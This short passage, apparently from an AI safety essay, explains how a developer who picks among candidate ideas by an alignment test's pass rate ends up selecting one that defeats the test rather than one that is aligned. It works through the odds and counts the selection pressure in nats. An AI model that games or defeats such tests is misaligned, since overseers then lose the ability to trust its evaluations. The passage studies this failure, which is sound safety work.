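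Now suppose the developer tries every idea 50 times on small systems and keeps the one with the highest pass rate. The idea that defeats the test passes all 50 times. An aligned idea does so only about once in 200 sets of trials, so even with ten aligned ideas the developer picks the bad one about 97 per cent of the time. The developer never used gradient descent against the test, but the repeated trials still applied up to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of selection and found the test's worst error. A second test not used in the search could expose the mistake, unless the same systems also defeat that test.
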